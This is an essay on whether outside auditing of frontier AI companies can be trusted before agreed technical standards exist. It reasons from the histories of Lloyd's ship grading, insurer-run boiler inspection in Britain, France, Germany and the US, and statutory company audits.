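# Can independent evaluation of frontier AI come before settled technical standards?

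## What is being asked, and what counts as a standard

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies also committed to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring an auditor.

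Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, together with the companies that build them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cutoff at systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. Independent evaluation means people outside those companies examine the systems, or the companies themselves, and report what they find. Users, insurers, investors and governments can use these reports because much of the relevant information is confidential and companies have reasons to be lenient when they assess themselves.

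Nobody has settled what outside evaluators of frontier AI should measure or what result would count as safe. As of December 2025, Brundage and colleagues found standards for this work "nascent", with evaluators typically working under bespoke, confidential contracts. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, complains in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that assessors without technical standards design their studies differently, which makes the results hard to compare. The question is whether an outsider's examination can deserve trust before these things are settled. Most of the evidence comes from the record of people who vouched for ships, boilers, company accounts and hospitals under comparable uncertainty.

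### The vocabulary, with a lift as the example

Writers on AI use "evaluation", "audit" and "certification" loosely, but the differences matter here. A passenger lift in an office building illustrates them. British law requires a competent person to examine such a lift thoroughly at least every six months, including its door interlocks, ropes, gearing, brakes and overload detectors. These details come from *Thorough examination and testing of lifts* (2008), a leaflet for lift owners from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator.

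Evaluation means measuring or investigating what a thing does or how an organisation behaves. It doesn't require a pass mark. For example, an examiner can measure how far a rope has worn, and the result is informative even if nobody has decided how much wear is too much.

Verification is checking whether a specific claim is true. If a lift's owner says that a contractor replaced the ropes in May, the examiner looks at the ropes and the invoice. In ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that two international standards bodies publish for this kind of work, verification applies to claims about things that have already happened, while validation applies to the plausibility of claims about future use, such as "this lift will cope with hospital beds". Brundage and colleagues use "verification" for both, and apply it to claims, commitments and properties alike. The distinction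 still matters because "This model will not help anyone build a weapon" is a claim about future use, which no record of past events can confirm.

An audit is an independent examination that verifies claims and evaluates the subject against stated criteria. An auditor of the building's lift arrangements would check the owner's claims (an examination every six months, dangerous defects repaired by the deadline, reports kept for at least two years) and judge the whole arrangement against the regulations.

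Under the ISO/IEC definition of an audit, someone has to define the requirements before the audit begins, but those requirements don't have to come from a settled technical standard. A "specified requirement" is any need or expectation that somebody has stated, in general or detailed terms, so an AI company's published safety policy would qualify. The same vocabulary includes inspection, in which the examiner may use professional judgement to compare a thing with general requirements. An outsider can therefore audit a company against its own promises, or inspect it against something as general as "adequately secure", without waiting for a standards committee. The weakness of such an audit is that the company wrote the requirements it is judged against, while the inspection's result depends on the examiner's judgement.

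Certification is a formal statement by an assessor that a product, person or organisation meets stated criteria. An assessor's signed statement that a lift conforms to a named standard would be a certificate, but a report that only lists the lift's defects and the date of its next examination is not. In *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US standards institute NIST, Carnahan and Phelps (2018) call the statement a supplier's declaration if the manufacturer signs it. They consider declarations suitable where the consequences of a fault are low, or where penalties and recalls can deal with bad products. Britain accepts a supplier's declaration for new lifts, which need no initial examination if their declaration of conformity is less than a year old.

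Accreditation is recognition by a higher body that an organisation is competent. When the organisation is an assessor, this means competent to assess others. For example, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service accredits firms that inspect lifts, and HSE treats this accreditation as a sign of competence but does not require it for the work. Hospitals also use the word for the approval they receive, though they are not assessors.

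The word "outside" also needs defining. ISO/IEC defines a third party as one that is independent of the provider of the thing being assessed and has no interest in it as a user. A consultant who acts on the provider's behalf and under its control counts as a first party, whatever the contract calls them. This test is demanding for AI. Brundage and colleagues report that developers who grant access to non-public information can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. At some point that influence becomes control, and the auditor formally becomes a first party. HSE, by contrast, allows an employee of the lift's owner to examine it if they are independent enough to be objective, but advises against using whoever does the routine maintenance, because that person would be assessing their own work.

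### Four things that "standards" can mean

People who say that AI auditing lacks standards may mean different kinds of standards. Carnahan and Phelps distinguish standards for the product, for the method of assessing it, and for the assessment process itself. It helps to split the last kind further, into rules about who may assess and rules about how assessors must behave.

| Kind of standard | Question | For a lift | For frontier AI |
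|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | What result is acceptable? | How much wear a rope may show | How much help with a biological weapon is too much |
| Methods | How should an assessor measure it? | How to test the brakes | How to tell dangerous skill from general knowledge of biology |
| Competence | Who may assess? | What an inspector must know about lifts | What an evaluator must know about AI and about the hazard |
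| Conduct | How must the assessor behave? | Whom to tell about a dangerous defect | What access to demand, what to publish, which payments to disclose |

"Settled technical standards" means agreed criteria and agreed methods, the first two rows. The items in the other two rows concern the assessor and can exist without agreed criteria or methods.

For lifts, all four exist in separate documents. One British Standard, BS EN 81, contains requirements for lifts, and another, BS 8486, specifies how to determine whether a new lift meets them. In the United States, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *Standard for the Qualification of Elevator Inspectors* (2024) covers only inspectors. It is meant to give governments, insurers, lift companies and building owners uniform criteria for training and qualifying them.

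Britain has looser rules on competence. HSE's *Thorough examinations and inspections of lifting equipment* states that the law does not define "competent person". Under a code of practice, that person should have enough practical and theoretical knowledge to detect defects and judge how much they matter. The scope of the examination also depends on their professional judgement. The rules on conduct, however, are exact. The examiner's report must contain eleven listed items. If the examiner finds a serious defect, they must tell the owner immediately and send a copy of the report to the enforcing authority, so the owner cannot hide it. The owner must give the examiner maintenance records and the manufacturer's instructions.

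Lift examiners do use technical standards. HSE notes that most common equipment has industry-standard procedures and criteria that a competent person would follow. But the law specifies the assessor's conduct more precisely than the depth of the assessment, and it does so in a field where the engineering is old and well understood.

Under the definition that Carnahan and Phelps take from an ISO/IEC guide, a standard is a document established by consensus and approved by a recognised body. A company's internal standards don't meet that definition, though they may well contain criteria. A settled standard can still be revised. According to HSE's *Safety assessment federation publication*, Britain's Safety Assessment Federation published guidelines on examining and testing lifts in December 1998 and replaced them in February 2006 because experience of applying them had shown that they needed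 revision. Even the field's terminology is fairly new. ISO/IEC added entries for "independence", "impartiality" and "verification" to its vocabulary only in the 2020 edition, sixteen years after the first.

Each absence causes a different problem. Without agreed criteria, an examiner can still report a finding, but the reader has to judge whether it is acceptable. Without agreed methods, two examiners of the same lift may produce figures that nobody can compare, which is the Frontier Model Forum's complaint. These are serious problems, but a careful reader can see them and allow for them. Missing rules on competence and conduct are harder to allow for, because a report of "no defects found" looks the same whether the lift is sound, the examiner didn't know where to look, or the owner asked for defects to be left out. Technical standards do not solve this problem. Aviation had many of them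 when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, and Brundage and colleagues draw a lesson from those crashes about excessive self-certification, which is a failure of conduct.

### How to read the earlier cases

There are three competing positions on what should happen next. The first is to start evaluating now and let standards grow out of practice, which is close to the Frontier Model Forum's hope that evaluation science and best practice will advance in parallel with longer-term standards. The second is to agree first on rules for assessors' competence, independence, access and reporting, and leave the technical standards for later. The third is to produce evidence before auditing anything, so that auditors have tests with a known connection to harm.

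History can help to choose between them only if we ask the same questions about every case. The most important question is when outsiders with something to lose first relied on the assessments. These might be insurers who set premiums by an assessment, lenders who release money because of it, or buyers who pay more. They lose money if the assessment is worthless, so their reliance is some evidence that it has value. The date an assessor opened is a poor guide, since anyone can print a report. Enthusiasm from the makers doesn't count either, nor does enthusiasm from a government that set up the scheme and wants it to succeed.

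Reliance can be misplaced, however, so one must also ask whether the assessors correctly told good from bad. An examiner who passes every lift may be popular for years. Better evidence would be that lifts with poor reports later had more accidents, or that several examiners found the same fault in the same lift. Such evidence is often thin for older institutions, and a case where people relied on assessments early, but no record shows the assessments were accurate, should count for less than its fame suggests.

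The remaining question is which of the four kinds of standard existed by the time outsiders relied on the assessments. The case supports starting early if outsiders relied on assessments that distinguished good from bad before there were agreed criteria and methods. It doesn't if the criteria and methods already existed, however informal the rest of the arrangement was. The worst combination is when outsiders rely on assessments that don't distinguish good from bad, because they then take risks they would have avoided had nobody assessed anything.

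Some cases will fall between having no rules and having a settled standard. An insurer may, for example, have a private limit for rope wear that no other insurer has agreed to. Several early assessors had house rules of this sort. Whether an AI evaluator could also work from house rules is a narrower question than whether it could work from no rules at all, and probably a more useful one.

The historical record calls for caution because accidents often come between the practice and the standard. Brundage and colleagues point out that American law required medicines to be approved before sale only after the sulfanilamide disaster of 1937 killed more than 100 people. Aviation is a partial exception. Industry leaders championed federal rules in 1926 because they thought aeroplanes would not reach their commercial potential without them, but regulators still tightened the standards significantly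 after crashes such as the one over the Grand Canyon in 1956. When a timeline shows assessment first and codification later, some of the learning in between may therefore have come from fatal accidents. That way of acquiring standards is less attractive if frontier AI can fail on a much larger scale.

The other is survivorship bias. Institutions that lasted have archives and historians, while a firm of inspectors that passed bad lifts, lost its clients and closed after four years has neither. If twenty bodies began assessing without standards and two survived, someone reading institutional histories would find only those two and conclude that the method works. The bias mostly favours starting early, but not entirely, because schemes that waited for agreed standards and never opened have left even fewer records. Well-documented failures therefore deserve more weight than their number suggests.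 The successes can show that assessment before standards is possible, but not how often it works.

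## Ships and steam boilers: insurers inspected before engineers agreed on codes

Marine underwriters, who pay out when an insured ship sinks, began grading ships in the 1760s, and the first published rules for classing them followed in 1834. British insurers began inspecting factory boilers in 1859, more than fifty years before the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published its rules for building them. In both trades, the people who relied on the inspections stood to lose money if the inspectors were wrong. It is harder to establish whether the inspectors could tell a sound ship or boiler from a bad one.

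### Grading ships without building rules

An underwriter setting the premium for a voyage in eighteenth-century London had to look at the ship himself or rely on second-hand reports, as the Global History of Capitalism Project's *The “A1” Reputation of the Lloyd’s Register of Shipping* explains. People in the shipping trade exchanged such reports at Edward Lloyd's coffee house. In 1760 some of the customers formed a society to compile the information, and in 1764 they published the first Register. The society, now called Lloyd's Register, graded ships but did not insure them, though it shared many members with the insurance market that grew out of the same coffee house.

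Surveyors gave each ship one grade for its hull and another for its equipment, such as rigging. The symbols kept changing. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *18th century Register Books*, the 1764 edition used A, E, I, O and U for hulls, with A the best, and "good", "middling" and "bad" for equipment. The 1768 edition used a, b and c for hulls and 1, 2 and 3 for equipment. The top grade first appeared as "A1" in 1775, and Royal Museums Greenwich's *Lloyd's Register Of Shipping* gives the same date. The Foundation attributes the changes to the society's search for the best way to describe a ship's condition.

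An entry also showed where and when the ship was built, who owned it and how it had been repaired. An underwriter could look this up and refuse to insure a doubtful ship or charge more for it. The grade influenced the premium but did not determine it. Underwriters held almost all of the eleven seats on the society's committee, and subscriptions to the book paid for the surveyors, so the surveyors worked for people who would lose money if a grade was too generous. To keep the information among subscribers, the society fined those who showed the book to outsiders.

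Nobody can now check how good the early grades were. The society's administrative records from 1760 to 1834 have disappeared, reputedly in the fire that destroyed the Royal Exchange in 1838 (Lloyd's Register Foundation, 2025). The surveyors may have followed private instructions that no longer exist. The early Register is therefore evidence that insurers will rely on grades without published rules, but it is little evidence of whether they were right to do so.

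The best-documented failure was a rule the society adopted in 1797. It let a ship built in London stay in the first class for thirteen years, but an identical ship from another British port for only eight. A well-kept nine-year-old ship from Whitby therefore ranked below a neglected twelve-year-old ship from the Thames. Builders outside London launched more than 40% of new British ships that year, and they and their customers were furious. They had no say in the rule, which was clear but judged a ship by its age and where it was built instead of its condition.

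In 1799 aggrieved shipowners helped found the Red Book, a register to rival the underwriters' Green Book. Most ships appeared in both. Critics complained that grades were inconsistent between ports and that neither society supervised its surveyors properly. By 1833 the Green Book had 163 subscribers and the Red Book 75, and both were short of money. The Global History of Capitalism Project concludes that competition made the grading less accurate. The subscription figures show that readers had lost confidence in the grading, but not that it had become less accurate.

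The two societies merged in 1834 under a committee of eight merchants, eight shipowners and eight underwriters. The new society published its first rules for classing ships that year and employed 63 surveyors, according to the University of Glasgow's *Lloyd’s Register of Shipping*. It barred surveyors from investing in ships they inspected and moved them between ports to keep them from growing too friendly with local builders. Surveyors in the ports earned £150 to £200 a year, when skilled workers in the city earned about £50, presumably to make bribes less tempting. Subscriptions rose to 721. The society had also reformed its governance and its surveyors' conduct, and cut the ordinary subscription from the Green Book's ten guineas to three, so the written rules may not explain the rise on their own.

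More detailed rules for building wooden ships followed. The society based them on records of which ships had lasted and which had sunk, so decades of surveying informed the code. Owners who built to the rules got fewer inspections and lower premiums. By then, Parliament was alarmed about shipwrecks. A Commons committee argued in 1836 that standard building rules would greatly improve British ships. Hansard records an MP in March 1837 blaming losses on defective building and equipment and, above all, defective management. Some seventy years of grading had evidently not made shipping safe, but the wreck totals mix graded and ungraded ships, so they cannot show whether grading helped.

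Even with written rules, the society still had to judge new kinds of ships that the rules did not cover. It listed its first two iron ships in 1838 as "experimental", which honestly told insurers that it had looked at the ships but could not yet vouch for the design. The label also made insurers nervous, and critics accused the society of holding back iron and steam. The society let shipbuilders try out techniques and later compiled the successful ones into rules for iron ships. It refused to class a steel ship in 1863 but began classing steel ships in 1867.

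Chain cables had a different gap, because Parliament settled the test method and criteria but neglected the question of who was fit to apply them. The society began requiring tests of ships' cables in 1862 and opened a testing station. In 1864 Parliament made testing compulsory and adopted the society's specifications. Less scrupulous testing firms then sprang up, and in 1871 the Board of Trade, the government department responsible, asked the society to do all the testing.

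### What a boiler inspector looked for

Engineers counted boiler failures and published their causes, which they had not done for ships. American researchers began this work before there were any boiler insurers. In 1824 Congress discussed barring high-pressure engines from steamboats, but its members had almost no information about boilers, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. The Franklin Institute, a society for the mechanical arts founded in Philadelphia that year, later ran experiments for the US Treasury and published its first report on them in 1836. Sinclair (1966), in *Early research at the Franklin Institute*, dates the whole investigation to 1830–1837.

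The Institute's committee dismissed as impossible a popular theory that hot plates split the water into its gases, which then exploded. This mattered to inspectors because they could look for a thin plate or a jammed valve but could do nothing about such gases. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, a statistical study of steamboats on America's western rivers, found that boilers had become steadily safer per person-mile from the start. An 1852 law cut explosions sharply at first, but the study concludes that federal research may have done more for safety than federal regulation.

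In Britain the engineer William Fairbairn set up an inspection service for factory boilers. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* dates the opening of Fairbairn's Manchester association to 23 January 1855. It opened with 271 members, and members paid £2 to join and thirty shillings a year per boiler. Fairbairn wanted to prevent explosions and to remove any excuse for government inspection.

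The association worked without a construction code and followed its own rules. In an 1863 letter, reprinted in a biographical chapter on Electric Scotland, Fairbairn explained that his inspectors left the thickness of plates to the makers because plates differed so much in quality. The inspectors examined existing boilers, pointed out defects and suggested remedies. Fairbairn also favoured testing boilers with water at one and a half times to twice the working pressure. According to Fressoz's *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, the association recommended a safety factor of five.

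Marten's *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* describes the inspector's work more fully. Marten, chief engineer of an insurance company in the English Midlands, thought the water test inadequate on its own because badly corroded boilers had survived it at double their working pressure. He wanted inspectors to examine every part, inside and out, at frequent intervals. He wanted them to look under brickwork and coverings, where leaks corroded the iron unseen, and to check for narrow furrows where plates flexed under changing pressure. They were also to look for scale, which kept water from cooling the metal, and for safety valves placed where closing the main steam valve cut them off. None of this required an agreed limit for corrosion, since in bad cases an inspector could see holes in the plate.

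Marten knew where to look because he had collected records of 1,046 explosions, following the Franklin Institute's example. He could not assign a cause to 397 of them. He attributed 145 of the rest to worn or corroded plates, 137 to excess pressure, 125 to faulty construction, faulty fittings or neglected repairs, 119 to collapsed internal tubes, and most of the others to low water or scale. Juries still lagged behind the engineers. In 1866, one in Leicester accepted the exploding-gas theory for a boiler that, in Marten's view, had burst because its manhole weakened the shell.

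### Why the insurer's money mattered

Fairbairn opposed insurance because he thought it would make owners careless, but many owners were dissatisfied that his inspection association lost nothing if a boiler burst after its inspectors had passed it. In 1859 the association's chief engineer left to help start a company that combined inspection with insurance. By 1865 that company covered more than 10,000 boilers, while the association had fewer than 2,000 throughout the 1860s. In 1864 the association gave in and began to guarantee the boilers it approved, later stating the sum as £300 each. It described the guarantee mainly as a pledge that it was inspecting in good faith.

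The first company's figures complicate the usual explanation that insurers inspect carefully because they pay for their mistakes. Fressoz reports that the company charged 17 shillings a year per boiler for inspection and only 3 shillings for insurance, and that about two in every 10,000 inspected boilers exploded each year. If each explosion had cost the insurer £300, the average loss would have been little more than a shilling per boiler a year. If the company had stopped inspecting and explosions had tripled, the loss would still have been under four shillings, so on these figures stopping would have saved it money.

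According to Bartrip, boiler owners often took out a nominal policy of perhaps £100 to get cheap inspection, and insurers with so little at risk sometimes did not bother to inspect. Having to pay out after an explosion was still an improvement on Fairbairn's original arrangement, under which the inspecting body lost no money if it passed an unsafe boiler. But the insurer's financial incentive to inspect carefully was only in proportion to the sum insured, so much of the pressure to inspect properly must have come from customers who were paying for inspection.

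The insurers also had limited power over those customers, since they could refuse to renew a policy but could not condemn a boiler. Many owners would not stop production for an internal examination, so the insurer had to either drop the client or inspect only the outside of the boiler. An evaluator faces the same choice when an AI company withholds access.

Insurance gave inspectors even less reason to care about people outside the contract. The Manchester guarantee covered damage to the boiler and surrounding property, but Bartrip notes that responsibility for dead and injured workers or passers-by remained unresolved. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation, voyage notes in the early Register refer to ships likely involved in the transatlantic slave trade. Investors could use a ship's grade to judge whether it was likely to arrive, but the people chained inside had no part in that arrangement.

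An AI insurer would therefore have to cover harm to third parties before its financial stake disciplined evaluators in the way that matters most. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) would like insurers to offer lower premiums to companies that undergo credible assessments. They concede that this is difficult because the risks are global and systemic, and they want liability law to assign responsibility clearly. Insurers also may not take part. Some have asked to exclude AI risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide quickly on these pending requests.

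### Did inspection prevent explosions, or did careful owners buy it?

According to Fressoz, about six in every 10,000 boilers in Britain exploded each year in the 1860s, compared with about two in every 10,000 of those that insurers inspected. Fairbairn claimed three accidents in eight years among an average of 1,600 boilers, a similar rate of 2.3 a year per 10,000. He was not a neutral source, since he founded the association and was its chief advocate, but the agreement between his figure and Fressoz's is reassuring.

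The national figure is less certain, because nobody counted Britain's boilers. Fressoz relies on insurers' estimates of 80,000 to 90,000 for the 1860s, but witnesses before a parliamentary committee in 1870 put the number between 100,000 and 200,000. Bartrip's table has 483 recorded explosions for the decade. With 200,000 boilers, that would be 2.4 explosions a year per 10,000 boilers, almost the same as the inspected rate. The threefold advantage therefore depends on the lower estimates being right.

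Selection may also explain some of the difference. A witness told the same committee that the firms paying for inspection were those with safety-conscious managers, who would have looked after their boilers anyway. Bartrip takes this seriously, and he judges that private inspection never brought explosions under control, chiefly because owners could decline it. In 1870 fewer than 20,000 boilers were under independent inspection.

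By the 1880s insurers covered about half of Britain's boilers, and from about 1870 explosions and deaths fell even though the use of steam was growing. Boilers must have become safer, because careful owners being more likely to buy insurance would not have reduced the national total. Fressoz credits the insurers' inspections. Bartrip accepts that inspections may have contributed, but he also points to better riveting, more careful management and mild steel, which began replacing wrought iron in 1865. The national figures don't show how much each of these contributed.

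Some direct evidence suggests that the inspectors could tell good boilers from bad. The chairman of one insurance company told the 1870 committee that owners had kept running defective boilers his firm had rejected, sometimes with disastrous consequences. He had an interest in telling such stories, and he left no count of rejected boilers that ran safely for years. Inspection still seems likely to have prevented some explosions, but it is very unlikely to explain the whole gap between two and six.

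International comparison shows how little the existence of an inspecting insurer guarantees. In 1867 Americans founded what became the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, on the principle, as HSB describes its own origins, that insurance would give owners an incentive to have boilers inspected. In Germany a brewery boiler exploded in 1865, killing one person, and more than twenty entrepreneurs responded by founding an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first TÜV, the group of German inspection bodies that now test everything from cars to medical devices, as Koivula and Tlaie recount. Fressoz gives these rates for 1882–92:

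| Country | Explosions a year per 10,000 boilers | Deaths a year per 10,000 boilers | Arrangement for boilers on land |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20 | 29 | No safety standards; insurer inspection reached few owners |
| United Kingdom | 4.9 | 2.4 | Insurers inspected about half; no construction rules |
| France | 4.8 | 4.7 | State rules from 1823, loosened in 1865 |
| Germany | 2.2 | 1.4 | Inspection associations |

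Hartford attracted too few customers to lower the national rate as British insurers had done. America also had many cheap, poorly supervised boilers in remote sawmills, so a lack of inspection cannot explain all of the difference. Germany's low rate is consistent with its associations having succeeded but does not prove that they did.

### From inspection records to codes

France tried the opposite order, imposing safety standards on boilers in 1823, before any had caused an accident in the country. An official circular of 1828 required thicker plate for wider boilers and higher pressures. It set the minimum thickness as t = 0.018d(n − 1) + 3, where d is the boiler's diameter and n its maximum working pressure in atmospheres. The state's mining engineers set a safety factor of ten, twice the Manchester association's, to allow for years of wear.

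The annual French inspection covered only the outside of the boiler and mostly checked that the required devices were present. British insurers usually visited five times a year, including one internal inspection, and tracked how corrosion progressed. According to an 1830 French engineering manual, complying with the rules protected owners legally even though most accidents came from poor maintenance. By the 1860s the two countries had similar explosion rates, if the British estimates are sound, and in 1865 France abolished its thickness rule.

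For gas storage tanks, however, the French approach worked better. Early British gasworks stored gas in sacks and old beer barrels, while French rules required guide rods, monitoring devices and nonflammable materials. London did not create a board to oversee gasworks until 1872, seven years after an exploding tank killed twelve people. Rules written in advance can forbid unsafe designs and materials, but they are much less useful against rust that starts years after a boiler leaves the factory.

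Insurers' records show that boilers needed construction rules too. Marten sorted 219 British explosions from the four years to 1870 and attributed 95 to faulty construction or repair, the largest group. Another 62 came from faults that only periodic examination would have revealed, and 54 from faults that a careful attendant should have prevented. He argued that periodic examination would have caught nearly all of these faults, but he worked for a company that sold such examinations. A code for makers and repairers would have prevented many of the 95 construction and repair faults before any inspection.

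Such codes took a long time to appear. Britain first regulated industrial boilers in 1902. In the United States, Massachusetts wrote boiler rules after a 1905 explosion in Brockton, and ASME's rules for stationary boilers followed in 1914, 47 years after Hartford began. Insurers' records could have supplied much of what a code needed, but inspectors did not always make them easy to use. The Manchester association investigated explosions across the country and circulated its findings every month without naming the sites. Marten complained that this made it hard to identify the cases and combine them with other records. The private inspectors also lobbied against compulsory inspection in 1869, and opposition from the independent bodies helped defeat later bills in the 1880s.

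Koivula and Tlaie draw the lesson from the TÜV that AI needs trusted assessors before its first disaster. The TÜV's German founders acted after one, and boiler inspectors everywhere learned what to look for from hundreds more. In Britain alone, recorded explosions killed 710 people in the 1860s. An AI evaluator who wants to start earlier needs another way to find out which faults matter. Fairbairn did this for boiler tubes in the 1850s by putting tubes of different lengths under water pressure until they collapsed. He found that longer tubes were weaker, which few engineers had suspected, and that stiff iron rings at intervals made them behave like short ones, which gave inspectors a specific feature to look for.

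## Company accounts: auditors worked for decades without accounting standards

Parliament first required British companies to have auditors in 1844, but British accountants did not set up a body to write accounting standards until 1970. A company's profit depends partly on estimates, such as how many years a machine will last, so checking it is partly a matter of judgement, unlike finding a hole in a boiler plate. Deciding whether an AI system is safe enough is also partly a matter of judgement. In this respect, company accounts are a closer precedent for frontier AI than ships or boilers.

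### Britain made rules for auditors first

In 1844 a parliamentary committee under William Gladstone reported on a wave of fraudulent companies. It argued that regular accounts, "if honestly made and fairly audited", would expose bad management. The Joint Stock Companies Act followed that year. According to *Development of the statutory financial audit*, a paper from a British inquiry into the audit market, each company registered under the Act had to appoint auditors every year, at least one of them chosen by the shareholders. The auditors could inspect the books at any reasonable time and call on the staff for help. They either confirmed the balance sheet, which lists what a company owns and owes, or made a special report. Copies of the report went to every shareholder and to a public registry.

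These rules covered the auditor's conduct fairly completely. The Act was much less detailed about the accounts themselves. It required a "full and fair" balance sheet but did not prescribe its contents. It also did not require auditors to know any accounting.

The *Companies Clauses Consolidation Act, 1845* (Irish Statute Book) supplied standard clauses for railways and other companies that Parliament created individually. It required an auditor to own at least one share and barred him from holding office in the company. He could hire an accountant at the company's expense but did not have to. As a shareholder, he stood to lose money if he missed a fraud, as did the underwriters who paid for ship surveys, but unlike them he could also gain from a flattering report by selling his shares before the truth came out.

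Neither Act worked well. Election by shareholders did not ensure that auditors were independent or competent, as witnesses told a House of Lords committee on railway accounts in 1849. *The Problematical Nature of Auditor Independence* (Edwards and West, 2021) quotes a railway journal's proprietor who said that directors chose the auditors in practice. Sir John Easthope, a former railway chairman, thought no audit was better than one by somebody who depended on the directors. The accountant William Quilter disagreed with the rule that auditors must hold shares, because he thought a man with no money in the company could act more independently.

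Amateurs could audit company accounts under the right conditions. Maltby and Chandler, in *Auditing*, describe the cotton mills of Oldham in the late nineteenth century, where untrained shareholders audited quarterly cash accounts. Shareholders discussed the results at general meetings, and local newspapers printed them. Cash accounts leave little to estimate. Each shareholder also had one vote regardless of how many shares he owned, so the directors could not easily ignore awkward questions. Professional auditors replaced the amateurs only after small groups of financiers had bought control of the mills, and those new owners relied little on published accounts.

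In 1856 Parliament made audits optional. It moved the auditing rules into a set of model articles that a company could adopt, amend or drop, because the government now wanted as few obstacles as possible to forming a company. Meanwhile accountants organised themselves. Scottish societies received royal charters in the mid-1850s, and the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales received one in 1880. By 1886, when audits were still optional for most companies, professional accountants examined the books of 725 of the 943 listed companies whose auditors are known. Parliament made audits compulsory again for most companies in 1900, but it did not require auditors to have professional qualifications or special experience until 1947.

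### America began with licences

New York began licensing certified public accountants in 1896, and other states followed. In 1917 the Federal Reserve published voluntary guidance, drafted by the accountants' national institute, on auditing the balance sheets that companies showed banks when seeking credit. *Public Company Auditing Around the Securities Exchange Act* (Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues, 2021) reports that auditors otherwise took much of their guidance from textbooks, above all Robert Montgomery's, which was first published in 1912 and had reached its fourth edition by 1933. From the 1920s the institute also worked with the New York Stock Exchange to make accounting and auditing practices more uniform.

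After the crash of 1929, Congress passed the Securities Act of 1933, which required audited accounts in the prospectuses of newly listed companies and let investors sue auditors for negligence. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which soon required audited annual reports from companies on the exchanges. The SEC had the power to write accounting standards itself but at first left the task to the profession. A committee of the institute issued its first accounting bulletins in 1939.

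| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Professional bodies or licences | 1850s in Scotland, 1880 in England and Wales | 1896 in New York |
| Professionals auditing most listed companies | By 1886, where the auditor is known | By 1926 |
| Compulsory audits | 1844–56, then from 1900 | 1934 |
| First body issuing accounting standards | 1970 | 1939 |
| Oversight of auditors from outside the profession | 2004 | 2002 |

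Both countries therefore had auditors with recognised training working for most large companies well before anyone issued authoritative accounting rules. In Britain the gap was at least 84 years. House rules and textbooks partly filled the gap, as private limits and engineers' habits had done for boilers.

### What an auditor could establish without accounting rules

The Lords committee of 1849 wanted railway auditors to check the entries in the accounts against vouchers, such as receipts and invoices. It also wanted them to check that each payment was legal and approved by someone with the authority to do so. The auditors were not to interfere in running the railway.

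An auditor who worked this way could trace an entry of £40 for coal to a merchant's invoice, and then to the board minutes recording the directors' approval of the purchase. He could count the money in the safe, ask the bank how much the company had on deposit, and compare both figures with the books. Each check had a definite answer, and none required an agreed way of calculating profit.

Auditors did depend on the company's books. If the directors had never entered a debt, there was no voucher to compare, and a clerk could forge an invoice. The Act of 1900 accordingly called for the auditor's opinion of the company's affairs "as shown by the books of the company". In 1918 an official committee considered deleting those words but concluded that no auditor could reasonably sign a certificate without them. Auditors also disagreed about how much to check. Lawrence Dicksee's textbook of 1892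 reported that some only compared the balance sheet with the books, while others thought they should trace every transaction to its source. Most practitioners did something between the two.

Valuation was a different problem, because honest auditors could examine the same vouchers and still accept different profits. Suppose shareholders put £12,000 into a new weaving company, which spends £10,000 on looms and keeps £2,000 in cash. In its first year it sells cloth for £6,000 and pays £5,000 for yarn, wages and coal, all in cash. It ends the year with £3,000 in cash, no unsold cloth and no debts.

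The auditors still need a value for the looms. One auditor accepts the directors' argument that looms in good repair are worth what they cost. Another expects the looms to last ten years, so he wants the company to deduct a tenth of their cost each year as depreciation.

| At the end of the first year | Looms kept at cost | Looms written down by a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | £3,000 | £3,000 |
| Looms | £10,000 | £9,000 |
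| Total assets | £13,000 | £12,000 |
| Shareholders' original money | £12,000 | £12,000 |
| Profit | £1,000 | Nothing |

Neither auditor has missed anything, and both are right about the cash. But suppose the company follows the first auditor and pays a £1,000 dividend every year. If the looms do wear out after ten years, the company will be left with £2,000 in cash and scrap looms. The shareholders will have received £10,000 that they thought was profit but was in fact their own capital.

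A careful reader could correct for this if the accounts stated how the company had valued its looms, so publishing the method was a partial substitute for agreeing on one. But a reader with shares in thirty companies would have had to redo thirty sets of accounts, and many companies published too little to make that possible.

In the late 1960s, British companies still accounted for similar items in different ways. In 1967 Associated Electrical Industries, which was resisting a takeover, forecast a profit of £10 million for the year. After the takeover, its new owner reported a loss of £4.5 million for that year. Auditors later attributed about £5 million of the £14.5 million difference to matters of fact and the rest to judgement. In 1970 the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales set up a committee to reduce the variety of accounting treatments.

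### The failures, and the rules that followed them

In 1878 the City of Glasgow Bank collapsed after its directors had hidden enormous losses behind false balance sheets. Its shareholders had unlimited liability, so the bank's creditors could pursue them for everything they owned. The bank had no outside auditor, because that choice was left to the directors, who had the most to hide. Its collapse is therefore better evidence for compulsory audits than against auditing without standards. Parliament responded in 1879 by requiring annual audits for banks that newly registered with limited liability.

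Two court cases in the 1890s then established what shareholders could expect of an auditor. The auditor of the London and General Bank had warned its directors that many of its loans were doubtful, but gave the shareholders only a vague hint. In 1895 the Court of Appeal held him liable for a dividend that the bank should not have paid. After that, an auditor who found a problem had to tell the shareholders, not just the management.

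In the second case, Kingston Cotton Mill, the court by contrast ruled in 1896 that the auditors had not been negligent. For years the mill's manager had exaggerated its stock of cotton and yarn, which inflated the profits, and the auditors had accepted his figures without counting anything. The court reasoned that taking stock was not part of an auditor's duty and that everybody had trusted the manager. Lord Justice Lopes called an auditor "a watch-dog, but not a bloodhound". An auditor could rely on the company's trusted staff unless something aroused his suspicion, and then he had to "probe it to the bottom".

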